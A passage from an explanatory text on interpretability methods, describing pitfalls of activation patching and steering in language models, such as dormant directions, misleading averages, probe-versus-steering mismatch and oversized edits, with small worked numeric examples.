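For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for vessels and −1 for other things, but later layers ignore it. They use the second, which is always 0 without patching. A ship is then (1, 0) and a coat is (−1, 0). If a researcher patches the ship into the coat along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, the coat becomes (0, 1). This changes the output because the second coordinate is now 1, although the model never used that coordinate to tell ships from coats. Distributed alignment search could find such a direction, because it selects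 directions that change the answer. Comparing the patched coordinates with their usual values would reveal the problem here.

Averages can also mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a case where steering had a smooth effect on average but moved a significant fraction of examples the wrong way. A claim about "boat" and "ship" therefore needs results for those two words as well as the average over many pairs.

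A failed change is harder to interpret. The model may have copied the information to other tokens before the edit, or it may use a second representation instead. For example, an edit to the last token of "LeBron James" leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. The prompt also affects the success rate. When Sakata and colleagues replaced a multiple-choice question with plain sentences, the rate for organisms in Qwen3 8B rose from 0.41 to 0.63.

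The direction may also be right for detecting an aspect but wrong for changing it. Suppose an activation is t(1, 0) + u(1, 1), where t is the aspect of interest and u is another one. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives exactly t, so the best probe for t points along (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to the activation raises t by 2 and lowers u by 1, while adding (1, 0) changes only t. *stefanhex's shortform*, a set of notes on LessWrong, explains that this is a general problem with trained probes. This problem can make a steering test fail or cause side effects like the spillover between overlapping axes that Kozlowski and Boutyline measured.

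### Changes that are too large

If a researcher makes a larger change because a small one had no effect, she can push the activation outside its usual range, where the model's behavior may reveal little about how it normally works. Suppose an activation has length 10 and she adds a vector of length 30 at right angles to it. The new length is about 31.6, so the model's usual rescaling before the next layer would shrink the original activation to about a third of its usual size. The answer could then change because the model has lost information about the word, regardless of what the added direction means.

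Repeating an edit at every layer has a similar risk, because the edits accumulate. If each edit adds a tenth of the activation's length in the same direction, 32 of them can add more than three times the original length.

The researcher can decide how far to move an activation by measuring how much natural activations vary along the chosen direction. If vessels lie between 4 and 8 and other things between −2 and 2, moving "coat" to 6 is a reasonable test, but moving it to 40 is not. Patching is less likely to produce an unnatural value because it takes the value from a real text, though the combination of old and new parts can still be unusual, as with the dormant pathway. She should also try several strengths and add random directions of the same length at each one. If the random directions start to change the answer at the same strength as the chosen direction, she is probably just moving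 the activation too far.
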